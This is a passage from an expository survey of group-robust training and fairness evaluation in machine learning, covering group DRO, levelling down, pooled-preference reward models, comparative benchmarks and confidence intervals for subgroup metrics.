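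Wrong labels are a more basic problem for methods that give extra weight to a model's mistakes, since the model also tends to get mislabelled examples wrong. If 500 of 10,000 training labels are false and only 100 examples belong to the minority, the list of mistakes could contain five false labels for every minority example. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead use a small reference set, built from validation examples with known groups and weighted towards the minority. They compare each training example with reference examples of the same class, and give more weight to examples that would bring the training data closer to the reference set. They report higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods, even when the false labels were concentrated in minority groups. The method still relies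 on correct class and group labels in the validation data.

### Levelling down

The table shows the two-slope example under each objective.

| Objective | Group labels needed | Slope | Majority's risk | Minority's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | None | 0.92 | 0.106 | 1.018 |
| Average loss of the worst-served tenth | None | 0.81 | 0.136 | 0.872 |
| Equal weight per group | In training | 0.60 | 0.260 | 0.660 |
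| Minimax | In training | 0.35 | 0.5225 | 0.5225 |
| Maximin relative improvement | In training | 0.33 | 0.544 | 0.518 |
| Separate slopes | In training and prediction | 1.00 and 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.500 |

Moving from the average-loss slope to the minimax slope roughly halves the minority's risk but makes the majority worse off, so it is a trade between the groups and not levelling down. If separate slopes are available, choosing the minimax model instead would close a risk gap of 0.4 by making both groups worse off, raising the majority's risk by 0.4225 and the minority's by 0.0225. Keeping separate slopes but deliberately worsening the majority's until its risk reached 0.5 would also close the gap without helping either group.

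Martinez et al. and Diana et al. both show that no model with equal risks can be better for any group than a minimax model. If every group has the same risk r, the worst group's risk is also r. Minimax training minimizes the worst group's risk, so no group's risk exceeds r under the minimax model. However, according to *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025), a model with equal losses is also minimax-optimal if no other model would lower every group's loss. The shared slope of 0.35 meets this condition.

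The intensive care study shows levelling down in real data. Martinez and colleagues adjusted their minimax model's outputs to equalise accuracy across the eight groups. The largest gap between groups narrowed from 17.1 to 11.4 points, but overall accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.4%, and the worst group's accuracy from 72.6% to 72.0%.

The case against accepting such a loss is strongest where nearly everyone affected is disadvantaged. Diana and colleagues give the example of models that identify children at risk of abuse. Making predictions worse for one group of children takes nothing from the privileged and gives nothing to anyone else. Dwork and colleagues compare it to a teacher who is told to reduce the gap between two groups of students within one semester. If the objective gives the gap a weight of λ and the total loss a weight of 1 − λ, then

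(1 − λ) × (L₁ + L₂) + λ × |L₁ − L₂| = 2λ × max(L₁, L₂) + (1 − 2λ) × (L₁ + L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the two groups' losses. At λ = ½, this is minimax training. Above ½, the total loss has a negative weight, so the teacher can improve the score by teaching the stronger students badly.

There are also reasons to accept some levelling down. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that where equal treatment is the main requirement, people might prefer a lottery to any inequity. When people compete for a fixed number of jobs or places, assessing one group more accurately can hurt another, so worse predictions for the first group may help the second. A rule that forbids large gaps might also push a developer to collect better data about the worse-served group, because the alternative is to lose accuracy for everyone else. But if better data isn't available, for example because the gap comes from noise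 that no measurement can remove, the rule only lowers accuracy for the other groups.

Minimax training avoids levelling down, but objections to the philosopher John Rawls also apply to it. Hashimoto and colleagues link the method to his argument that a just society makes its worst-off group as well off as possible. Critics of Rawls object that this principle is extremely averse to risk and considers an abstract worst-off group instead of individuals. Among 1,000 people in the two-slope example, moving from average-loss to minimax training lowers the minority's total loss by about 50 and raises the majority's by about 375. Supporting this change means valuing a reduction in the minority's loss at least 7.5 times as highly as an equal reduction for the majority. Supporting equal group weights, or a limit on the worst group's risk, requires a smaller ratio.

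### Reward models trained on pooled preferences

The same choice arises in training AI assistants. Developers show human raters pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict which one a rater will prefer. They then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. In the usual model, a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. Fitting one set of scores to everyone's comparisons is ordinary empirical risk minimisation, with the raters as the population.

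Suppose 90% of raters choose a short answer over a long one 80% of the time, and the other 10% choose the long one 80% of the time. The short answer wins 74% of the pooled comparisons, so a model fitted to them scores it 1.05 higher than the long one. Models fitted to each group separately would score it 1.39 higher for the majority and 1.39 lower for the minority. More comparisons from the same mix of raters wouldn't change the pooled result.

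Training the assistant can replace this compromise with the answer the majority prefers. If the assistant simply maximises the score, it always gives the short answer, even if the groups are split 51 to 49, because the short answer would still win 50.6% of comparisons. Developers usually limit how far training can move the assistant from its starting point, which softens the effect. The conflict disappears if the assistant can tell from the conversation which kind of answer the user wants.

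Max-min training applies the minimax idea to these scores. It fits a separate reward model for each group and trains the assistant to maximize the lowest group average. Suppose there is also a medium-length answer that both groups score 1.0, compared with 1.39 for their favourite and 0 for their least favourite. The pooled model still ranks the short answer first. Max-min training chooses the medium answer because its lowest group score is 1.0, while the short answer's is 0.

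This result depends on setting each group's least favourite answer to 0. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so the data can't show whether one group's 1.0 is worth as much as another's. Relative improvement would be a natural common scale, but the developer would still have to choose a baseline. To use max-min training, the developer also needs to know which raters belong together. If the developer infers the groups from the ratings, a few careless or malicious raters could look like a minority with unusual tastes, and the objective would give them great influence over the assistant.

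Group DRO can lower a model's loss without improving its predictions. In Fodeh and colleagues' experiments on clinical messages, standard group DRO lowered the average group loss compared with ordinary training, but it also lowered F1, a score that accounts for both missed and false labels, by 2.11 points for the main labels and 1.35 for the detailed ones. Their own version, which changes the weights more steadily, raised both F1 scores by 1.13 points. Lowering a reward model's worst-group loss might likewise fail to improve the assistant's answers, so developers would need to have raters from each group judge those answers directly.

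## Comparative trials of the training methods

Researchers who propose a training method usually report that it beats ordinary training, but they also choose the data, the competing methods and how carefully to tune each one. Trials that test many methods under the same rules are more reliable. Idrissi and colleagues (2022) ran one that included simple balancing of the training data, and their title states the result: *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Also in 2022, Gardner and colleagues compared methods, including tree models, and Pfohl and colleagues ran a comparison on groups of patients. In 2023, the MEDFAIR benchmark compared methods on medical images, and Yang and colleagues compared them under many kinds of shift between training and test populations.

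### Thirteen methods against well-tuned ordinary training

Tan and colleagues argue that many earlier comparisons covered a single field or tuned the methods too little, so a method could win because the others were poorly set up. Their February 2026 benchmark tests 13 methods on seven image data sets. Six show people or skin conditions, and the seventh is Waterbirds. Each data set has two groups, such as men and women or lighter and darker skin. The researchers kept the group proportions of the published data, which are artificial in Waterbirds. They started every method from the same pretrained ResNet-18, tuned each with 100 to 200 trial runs per data set, and averaged the reported scores over five runs.

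The researchers used group labels to choose the settings even for ordinary training. They took the best score that any candidate model achieved for each group, then picked the candidate closest to that pair of scores. Suppose one candidate is right for 90% of the majority and 80% of the minority, and another for 88% and 84%. The best scores are 90% and 84%, so the rule picks the second candidate, which is two points away rather than four. If the majority makes up 90% of the data and the minority 10%, choosing by average accuracy would favour the first, by 89.0% to 87.6%. Ordinary training was therefore a strong baseline, because the selection rule already helped the minority somewhat.

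Few methods beat it consistently. One method could not handle the seven classes of FairFace, which leaves 90 combinations of method and data set. By the benchmark's own classification:

- 29 improved results for both groups.
- 9 helped the worse-served group at the other's expense.
- 39 made results worse for both.
- 13 helped the better-served group and harmed the other.

Group DRO made both groups worse off on five of the seven data sets.

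RandAugment, the most reliable method, trains the network on randomly altered copies of the pictures, such as rotated or shifted ones. It did not use group labels in training, although the researchers still used them to choose its settings. It raised the worst group's score by about 0.7 points on average and never lowered it. The gap between groups narrowed on only two of the seven data sets, despite the abstract's claim of consistent "parity gains" from augmentation. On the other five, the better-served group gained slightly more.

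Tan and colleagues also ran a significance test on the methods' average ranks and concluded that most do not significantly outperform ordinary training. The test has little power with 13 methods and seven data sets, because two average ranks must differ by almost seven places to be significantly different at the 5% level. Failing to find a difference is therefore much weaker evidence that the methods perform similarly than the equivalence tests that Singh and colleagues used.

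A better reason for doubt is that the results of ordinary training varied so much with routine settings. The main comparison allowed either of two optimisers (rules for turning gradients into training steps) for each method. In a separate test on Fitz17k, a set of skin pictures, switching ordinary training to a third optimiser, AdamW, raised the worst group's score from 88.4 to 90.5, which only one of the 13 methods had beaten. On Waterbirds, halving the number of pictures per training step raised worst-group accuracy from 84.2% to 87.0%, which only two methods had beaten. The other methods might have gained from the same changes, but a study that tunes its own method and leaves the baseline at default settings could easily report an improvement of this size.

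### How often a smaller gap was a real gain

Readers can also use the published averages to count how often a method narrowed the gap and to see how the worse-served group fared when it did.

| Data set | Methods | Narrower gap | Worst group's score rose | Worst group's score fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 13 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| UTKFace | 13 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| FairFace | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Facet | 13 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
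| HAM10000 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Fitz17k | 13 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Waterbirds | 13 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| All | 90 | 35 | 23 | 12 |

The methods narrowed the gap in 35 of the 90 combinations. In 12 of these, the gap narrowed only because both groups did worse, which is called levelling down. In 18 of the other 23, both groups did better, so improving results for the worse-served group seldom required making them worse for the other group.

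The overall count overstates how well the methods work. Fitz17k and Waterbirds account for 15 of the 23 gains, and on Fitz17k only one method did better than a change of optimiser would have. On the four sets of photographs of people, there were eight cases of levelling down and five real gains. Many of the differences are also smaller than the variation between runs. The one gain on CelebA, for example, is 0.02 points.

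Levelling down was most common with methods that directly penalise the difference between groups. One of these, GapReg, never improved results for both groups, and on five data sets it made both worse. Similarly, a method for removing bias from CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, narrowed the gap on CelebA from 16.0 to 13.7 points but lowered the worst group's accuracy from 67.4% to 66.4%.

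Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models, which answered questions about the pictures without any training on the task. When telling men from women on UTKFace, four of the largest had worst-group accuracy of at least 95.8%, compared with 91.8% for the trained ResNet-18. When judging whether people in CelebA had wavy hair, the same four had worst-group accuracy between 32.7% and 80.5%, compared with 83.8% for the trained network. Some of that shortfall may come from different standards for what counts as wavy, since the trained network had learned from the data set's own labels. One of the four, LLaVA, had a gap of only 0.7 points between men and women when judging whether a face was visible, but its overall accuracy was 58%, almost ten points below the trained network's. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current ones.

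### Misleading clues and ordinary demographic groups

Group DRO did poorly in this benchmark, although Sagawa and colleagues had reported gains of 25 points or more with it on Waterbirds and CelebA. The main reason for the difference is probably that Tan and colleagues divided Waterbirds by background alone, so nothing led group DRO to give extra weight to waterbirds on land.

The same study also compared accuracy across backgrounds separately for waterbirds and landbirds, which revealed a gap that grouping by background alone had concealed. Under ordinary training, this gap averaged 33.5 points, although overall accuracy differed by only 2.9 points between the two backgrounds. Group DRO left the average gap at 32.7 points. Resampling reduced it to 9.1, and DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data, reduced it to 2.2. Resampling and DFR therefore corrected the network's reliance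 on the background, but worst-group accuracy by background alone barely reflects that correction.

The benchmark's settings may also have hurt group DRO's performance. Its strongest L2 penalty was a tenth of what Sagawa and colleagues had needed on CelebA and a hundredth of what they had needed on Waterbirds. The benchmark used early stopping, which had also worked for Sagawa and colleagues, but it based the stopping point on the overall validation score.

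Training a separate model for each background did far worse than any other method on Waterbirds. Accuracy on the worst group was 64.5%, almost 20 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. About 85% of the training pictures with water backgrounds show waterbirds, but only 22% of the test pictures with water backgrounds do. A classifier trained only on water backgrounds therefore becomes biased toward predicting waterbirds, although most of the birds it is tested on are landbirds. The mathematical result that splitting never hurts with unlimited data assumes that each group's data have the same distribution in training and testing, which is not the case here.

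Gaps caused by misleading clues are easier to correct than most demographic gaps because a better rule exists and the network has often partly learned it. Training on balanced data or fitting a new last layer can make the network rely on that rule. If the gap comes from noise, or from people with the same features having different outcomes, the network has no such rule to use.

### Groups that include the label

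Some of the largest gains in recent trials come from tables of ordinary records, with no artificial clue. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, compared their method with 30 others. A *tabular foundation model* has already been trained on many tables. It predicts a new case by comparing it with labelled examples supplied alongside it, usually without further training. The five main data sets cover incomes, bank marketing, credit card defaults, online shopping and taxi rides.

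The researchers kept the data's original proportions but defined each group by an attribute and the label together, such as high-earning women. The table gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups and the unweighted average across the four, both averaged over attributes, data sets and three runs.

| Method | Group labels in training | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | None | 72.1% | 44.7% |
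| XGBoost (boosted trees) | None | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| TabPFN (foundation model) | None | 73.8% | 47.9% |
| Neural network, group DRO | Inferred | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| TabPFN, adapted with group DRO | Inferred | 79.3% | 72.6% |
| Neural network, group DRO | True | 76.5% | 71.8% |
| TabICL (foundation model), balanced examples | True | 80.1% | 72.0% |
| TabPFN, adapted with group DRO | True | 79.3% | 73.7% |

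Moving from a plain neural network to boosted trees or a foundation model improved results for the worst group by one to three points, while changing the weights on the groups improved them by about 25. A more flexible model helps so little here because the groups are defined partly by the label. Singh and colleagues proved that a flexible model already serves every group as well as possible if it can recognise the groups from the features. No model can recognise high-earning women that way, because whether someone earns a lot is what it has to predict. In the image benchmark, by contrast, a person's sex or skin type is often visible in the picture, so ordinary training had less room for improvement.

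Much of the gain probably comes from predicting the rarer outcome more often. About 85% of the shopping sessions end without a purchase. Suppose one model is right for 95% of those sessions and 60% of the sessions with a purchase, while another is right for 87% and 82%, respectively. The second model has the higher plain average over the two outcomes, 84.5% against 77.5%, but is right for fewer sessions overall, 86.3% against 89.8%. Kim and colleagues report the plain average, so readers cannot tell from their tables how much overall accuracy their method loses.

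That does not seem to be the whole explanation, because giving the two labels equal weight should then have worked nearly as well. When the researchers fine-tuned TabPFN with equal label weights, worst-group accuracy was only 48.4%, compared with 69.0% when they fine-tuned nearly all of the same model with group DRO. The low result is surprising, and it may mean that fine-tuning with equal weights stopped while the model was still close to its starting point.

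Their own method changes only 8,320 of the model's parameters (0.016%), which control how much weight each labelled example receives. It finds the groups by clustering the model's internal representations within each label. The researchers examined how this works on simulated data with two groups of 45% each and two of 5% each. For the typical case from a small group, examples from its own group received 23% of the weight before adaptation and 56% afterwards.

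Balancing the examples by hand did almost as well. TabICL, another foundation model, had a worst-group accuracy of 47.5% with its usual examples and 72.0% with examples balanced by group, using the same parameters both times. This simple remedy requires true group labels.

The gains were much smaller on census records from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Adapting TabPFN with inferred groups raised average worst-group accuracy across the three states from 66.8% to 71.1%. In Massachusetts, however, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9% and also lowered the average accuracy over groups. A similar loss appeared when a model trained in Massachusetts made predictions for Michigan. Kim and colleagues suggest that the inferred groups did not match the ones used in the evaluation, since using true group labels removed much of the loss in that case.

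When groups are inferred, results can also depend heavily on how many groups the developer chooses. Across the five main data sets, the worst-group accuracy of the neural network trained with group DRO fell from 63.8% with two clusters per label to 44.0% with four, no better than ordinary training. The foundation model's accuracy varied less, but still fell from 72.6% with two clusters to 61.4% with eight. The rankings of some weaker methods also call for caution, because Kim and colleagues copied the scores of eight methods from an earlier paper rather than rerunning them.

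### Group labels in model selection

A method can avoid group labels in training and still need them later, when the developer refits the last layer or chooses which version of the model to keep. *ProME* sorts published results by the access each method has to group labels. The figures below are worst-group accuracy, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not.

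| Use of group labels | Methods | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| None | Inferred groups with group DRO | 83.1% |
| Choosing the final model | Four methods | 76.3% to 82.1% |
| Refitting the last layer or other parts, and choosing | Six methods | 80.9% to 87.0% |
| Training the network, and choosing | Group DRO and balanced sampling | 81.3% to 83.4% |

Every method beat ordinary training by at least 17 points, but methods with more access to labels did not reliably do better. The figures come from different papers with different settings, so small differences between methods mean little. The method that *ProME* proposes scored highest, at 87.0%, and most of its lead over the next best comes from CivilComments. It leads by only 0.2 points on Waterbirds and trails an older method on CelebA.

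The paper's controlled tests are more informative. In its first stage, the method divides the training pictures into two halves according to how clearly the network's representation supports the correct label, and penalises the network for treating the halves differently. In the second, it refits the last layer on a small set of validation pictures with group labels. The researchers compared four versions of the first stage on Waterbirds. Before the refit, worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2%. After it, all four scored between 90.3% and 91.6%, and the version with no penalty did slightly better than the full method. Most of the benefit on this data set therefore came from the pictures with group labels.

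The source of those pictures also affects worst-group accuracy. When the researchers refitted the last layer on balanced pictures from the training set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8%, compared with 92.5% when they used the validation set. On CelebA the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%. They attribute the larger gap on Waterbirds to the size of its smallest training group, which has 56 pictures, compared with 1,387 in CelebA. The network had also already trained on those 56 pictures and may have memorised them, leaving the new last layer with little to learn from them.

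Which saved version of the network is used can matter as much as which method is used. On CelebA, refitting one saved version gave 86.9%, while refitting several and keeping the best on validation data gave 89.3%. But validation results do not always hold in testing. In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, the effect on the two groups fell into the same category in validation and testing for only 49 of the 90 combinations. DFR seemed to improve results for both groups on all seven data sets in validation, but did so on only two in testing. Its validation scores may be too high because it fits the network's last layer to held-out data.

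*ProME* reports only worst-group accuracy for its main comparisons, so nobody can tell from them what the other groups gained or lost.

### Choosing what data to collect

Developers who can still collect data may not need equal group sizes, which can be expensive to achieve. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* how many other mixtures would work as well as equal groups. They trained image and text models on 343 constructed mixtures for each of four data sets: new versions of Waterbirds and UrbanCars, and subsets of CelebA and CivilComments. Each mixture had four groups, defined by the label and one other attribute, and the test gave every group equal weight.

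On each data set, many unequal mixtures matched the balanced one and some beat it. The mathematical reason is that the developer needs to remove the correlation between background and label, and equal group sizes are only one way to do that. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, and 70% of each type appear on water. The four groups then have shares of 35%, 15%, 35% and 15%, but the background carries no information about the type of bird. In the linear model that Pan and colleagues analyse, the best classifier ignores the background, as it would with four equal groups.

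This reasoning assumes unlimited data. In a real sample, a group with a 15% share still supplies fewer examples, and the power law of Rolf and colleagues would predict higher loss for that group if its members follow a pattern of their own. The result also assumes that the attribute is misleading. If the groups need different rules, as in the two-slope example, removing the attribute's correlation with the label does not remove the conflict between those rules.

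Pan and colleagues use the same model to calculate which change in the mixture would raise the average over groups fastest. From many starting points, this change is close to simple balancing, but from some it is very different. They picked three starting points where the theory predicted a large difference, then added data step by step. Their method brought the fastest improvement on all four data sets. Because they chose cases that favoured it, the experiment shows that a method can do better than balancing, but not how often a developer would benefit from using it.

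They also applied it to resampling on Waterbirds, from one of those starting points. Repeating pictures until the groups were equal left worst-group accuracy at about 37%, while repeating them towards the calculated mixture raised it to 54%. The size of this gain needs checking, because the same table lists a worst-group accuracy for another method that is higher than its average across all groups, which is impossible. To use the calculation, a developer must first estimate how easily the model can detect each attribute, and the computation quickly becomes harder as attributes are added.

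### Limits for deployed systems

In most of these trials, the training and test data come from the same collection. The census records are an exception. With TabPFN, predictions based on Arizona records were right for only 61.6% of the worst-served group in Massachusetts, compared with 77.0% for predictions based on Massachusetts records. Kim and colleagues also tested a second version of their method, which trains the model against mixtures of predictions from different subsets of the examples. It raised accuracy for this group to 73.8% when the predictions were based on Arizona records, but lowered it to 72.8% when they were based on Massachusetts records. A developer would therefore have needed group-labelled data from the place of use to choose the right version.

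The test sets are also small for comparing groups. HAM10000, one of the sets of skin pictures, has about 10,000 images, and the benchmark uses a tenth of them for testing. That tenth includes roughly 140 malignant cases, split between patients under and over 60. Under ordinary training, the gap between the age groups was 4.1 points, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points across runs. If a method changed the gap by one point in such a trial, a hospital could not tell whether it would do the same for its own patients.

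Most of the image trials divide people into two groups, such as white and non-white, but groups in a real service are rarely so simple. This division can hide opposite effects on different ethnic groups. The trials also treat the recorded labels as correct. If a hospital diagnoses one group late, a method can improve its score for that group by reproducing the late diagnoses more accurately.

None of the trials followed what people did with the predictions. Loan applicants are affected by the lender's cutoff and interest rate, and patients are affected by whether a doctor acts on the model's warning. A gain of two percentage points in worst-group accuracy could change many decisions or none, depending on whether the corrected cases lie near the cutoff. To measure the effect, researchers would have to run the old and new models side by side in the same service and record outcomes for each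 group.

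## Measuring performance subgroup by subgroup

Any claim that a method helped or harmed a small group depends on how well someone measured the model's performance in that group. *Disaggregated evaluation* means calculating a performance measure separately for each group instead of once for everyone. The calculation is simple, but the results are hard to interpret because small groups give noisy figures, some measures vary with how common an outcome is, and the model may perform worst for a group that nobody recorded.

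### Choosing groups and measures

Combining attributes quickly produces a long list of groups. With two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic categories, an auditor can define 89 groups using one or more attributes. *meval*, a software toolkit for medical imaging (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), lets the user set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes to combine. A minimum size makes the results more reliable, but it excludes the rarest groups, which a shared model may serve worst.

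The auditor also has to choose whom to compare each group with. The toolkit compares women under 25 with people who differ in both respects, such as men of 25 and over. This takes far fewer tests than comparing every pair of groups. But if the model did worse for all young people, regardless of sex, the result would look like a problem specific to young women.

Many performance measures depend on how common the outcome is. A model that calls every skin lesion benign is right 99% of the time in a group where 1% of lesions are malignant, and 90% of the time in a group where 10% are. Precision, the fraction of positive predictions that are correct, falls as the outcome becomes rarer, as in the earlier example of a disease and its symptom. Sutariya and Petersen therefore recommend against comparing groups by measures based on precision, such as F1. The AUC doesn't have this problem, because it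 depends only on how the model ranks cases.

The usual measure of calibration error, which averages the distance between a model's scores and the observed rates, tends to be higher for smaller groups even when the model is equally well calibrated for all of them. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and gives everyone in a group a score of 0.5. By chance alone, the observed rate will differ from 50% by an average of 5.6 percentage points in a group of 50 people, but by only 0.6 points in a group of 5,000. The model will therefore seem worse calibrated for the smaller group. Corrected versions of the measure remove most of this bias.

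Sutariya and Petersen found significant differences in accuracy between groups of skin lesion patients, but none in AUC. They attribute the accuracy differences mainly to how common malignant lesions were in each group. On chest X-rays, they tested how well a model recognised images with no sign of disease. Racial groups again had similar AUCs, but differed significantly in specificity, which here is the fraction of images with disease that the model did not pass as clear. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but a single cutoff produced different rates of false all-clears. An auditor who checked only the AUC would have missed this difference.

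### Confidence intervals for small and large groups

A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. If a model is right for a fraction p of n people, the simplest interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Suppose the measured accuracy is 90% in both a group of 50 and a group of 5,000. The standard error is 0.042 for the small group and 0.0042 for the large one, so the 95% margins of error are 8.3 and 0.83 percentage points. The interval is ten times narrower for the large group because its width shrinks with the square root of the group's size.

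The simple formula works badly for small groups. If the model is right for all 50 people in a group, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if perfect accuracy were certain. Sutariya and Petersen avoid this by using the *Wilson interval*, the range of true accuracies compatible with the result.

| People in group | Correct predictions | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
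| 50 | 45 | 81.7% to 98.3% | 78.6% to 95.7% |
| 50 | 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 89.2% to 90.8% | 89.1% to 90.8% |

Even large gaps are easy to miss with 50 people. If the true accuracy is 90% in the large group and 80% in the small one, a standard significance test at the 5% level will detect the difference in only a little over half of samples. Testing many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. If there are no real gaps, an auditor who runs 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The *Bonferroni correction* guards against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but the chance of detecting the ten-point gap then falls below a third. The toolkit uses a slightly less strict version, which relaxes the threshold after each significant result.

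*Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) illustrates this problem in heart ultrasound images. One model did better on white patients than on Black or Asian patients, but the smaller groups had so few patients that the differences were not statistically significant, even without a correction for multiple tests. This result is consistent with both equal performance and a serious gap. To support a claim of equal performance, an auditor would need an equivalence test like those of Singh and colleagues, and enough patients to run it.

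These intervals also treat the model as fixed, so they reflect chance in who ends up in the test set but not the variation between training runs, which can be large for small groups.

### The largest gap over all possible groups

An auditor might try to avoid choosing groups by looking for the largest gap in any group at all. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, studied when this is possible. They define the quantity to estimate as the maximum, over all groups g, of

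w(g) × |average loss in g − average loss overall|

where w(g) is the weight given to the group. They prove that if every group has a weight of 1, whatever its size, no method can reliably estimate this maximum from a finite sample.

A sample can't rule out a tiny group with terrible results. Suppose a model makes no mistakes in one population, while in another it is wrong about one person in a million. The largest gap between a subgroup's error rate and the overall error rate is 0 in the first population and almost 1 in the second. But 99% of samples of 10,000 people from the second population would contain no mistakes, so they would look like samples from the first.

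The unweighted maximum would not be very informative even if someone could calculate it, because Khani and colleagues allow groups defined by the outcome as well as the features. "Everyone the model gets wrong" therefore counts as a group. If the model's overall error rate is 5%, that group has an error rate of 100% and a gap of 0.95.

Estimation becomes possible if small groups count for less. Khani and colleagues set the weight to

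w(g) = (group share)ᵏ, with k between 0 and 1

and show how to find the maximum without checking every group. It is enough to sort people by loss and try each place to divide the list, because one side of some division always has the largest weighted gap.

The sample size that guarantees an error of at most ε grows in proportion to 1/ε^(2 + 2/k). Halving the permitted error therefore requires 16 times as many people if k = 1 and 64 times as many if k = ½. A smaller k gives small groups more weight but requires more data.

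The protection for small groups is still weak. If k = ½ and the largest weighted gap is 0.1, the gap in a group with a quarter of the population can be at most 0.2. In a group with 1% of the population, it could be as large as 1, which is no limit for a loss between 0 and 1. Despite the impossibility result, an auditor can still measure performance for a short list of named groups, provided each has enough members in the test data.

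### Worst-group accuracy when there are many groups

Worst-group accuracy, the main measure in many of the training trials, tends to fall as the number of groups rises, even if the model is equally accurate for all of them. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in every group, and the test set has 50 cases from each. The lowest measured accuracy will average about 74% with four groups and 65% with 100, because more groups give more chances for an unusually low score.

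Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, measured how worst-group accuracy changed with the number of groups. They redrew photographs in different visual styles, such as "autumn leaves" or "thunder", and defined each group as one type of object in one style, so eight types and eight styles made 64 groups. In training, each type appeared mostly in one style. On textures, worst-group accuracy fell from 54.3% with four groups to 33.3% with 16 and 4.3% with 64. On birds, the figures for the same numbers of groups were 84.2%, 93.5% and 84.2%. Worst-group accuracy therefore tends to fall as groups are added, but other differences between data sets can outweigh this effect.

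A score near zero is also a poor guide for choosing a model's settings, since many settings give almost the same score. Mussard and colleagues propose choosing them by the average accuracy of the few worst groups instead. The table shows the worst-group accuracy on test data with 64 groups for three ways of choosing the settings. All the models used subsampling.

| Data set | Settings chosen by average accuracy | By worst group | By average of worst three |
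|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Aerial pictures | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

Choosing by average accuracy on the three worst groups beat choosing by the worst group alone on five of the six data sets, though only the gains on birds and plants were large compared with the variation between runs. With 16 groups, it did better on only three of the six. With 64 groups, choosing by ordinary average accuracy also beat choosing by the worst group on four of the six data sets, so noise in the worst group's measured accuracy can defeat the purpose of choosing by it.

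An average across groups can hide very low accuracy on one of them. Accuracies of 40%, 80% and 80% average about 67%, which is higher than the average for three groups at 65%. Mussard and colleagues use the average only to choose settings and still report worst-group accuracy at the end. An auditor could report both the average and the worst-group accuracy, along with the number of groups and their sizes.

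### Comparing each group with its best attainable model

How much a group loses by sharing a model depends on both the shared model's accuracy for that group and the accuracy of the best model available for it. The heart attack model is right for 90% of men and 80% of women. If the best available models for each group are right for 95% of men and 81% of women, men lose five percentage points by sharing a model and women lose one, even though the shared model is less accurate for women.

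To estimate the best performance attainable for each group, a developer can train flexible models with group membership as an input, as well as separate models for each group, and record each group's best result on new cases. This may underestimate what is possible for a small group, because its own model has little data to learn from. It may also overestimate what is possible if the developer tries many models on a small test set, because the best score may be due to chance.

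*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* argues that even a model that is the best possible one for every group will usually have results that differ between groups. The argument assumes representative data, correct labels and a setting where accurate prediction serves everyone's interests. Suppose people at low risk have a 5% chance of a disease and people at high risk a 60% chance, whatever their group. With only this information, the most accurate rule predicts disease only for people at high risk. It is wrong for 5% of those at low risk and 40% of those at high risk. If the groups differ only in the share of members at high risk, the results are as follows.

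| Measure | Group A, 20% at high risk | Group B, 50% at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| Sensitivity (sick people identified) | 75.0% | 92.3% |
| Specificity (healthy people cleared) | 90.5% | 70.4% |
| Precision | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Accuracy and specificity are higher for group A, sensitivity is higher for group B, and precision is equal. The model treats people with the same risk identically, so all the differences come from the groups' different mixes of risk. Group B already has the best possible predictions, so the only way to equalise accuracy is to make group A's predictions worse.

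A better model can also look worse on a single measure. In the researchers' simulations, adding group membership as an input generally improved log loss when membership carried extra information about the outcome. But sensitivity often rose while specificity fell, or the reverse.

### Controlled comparisons and their limits

To correct for this, the researchers compare each group with a reweighted version of the whole population, as they did in their census experiment. In the example, half of group B is at high risk. Reweighting the whole population so that half of it is also at high risk lowers the overall accuracy to 77.5%. This equals group B's accuracy, so the mix of risks explains the whole gap. If group B's accuracy were 72%, 5.5 points would remain unexplained.

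An auditor can match the groups on their features, their outcomes or the model's scores. For a group-blind model, matching on features removes the performance gap under covariate shift, when the same features imply the same outcomes in every group. Matching on outcomes removes it when the groups differ only in how common the outcome is, as when a disease is more common in one group but causes the same symptoms in all of them. Matching on scores removes it when a given score means the same risk in every group, so any remaining gap is a sign of miscalibration. If each group has its best possible model, matching on scores is enough to explain the gap, even under outcome shift.

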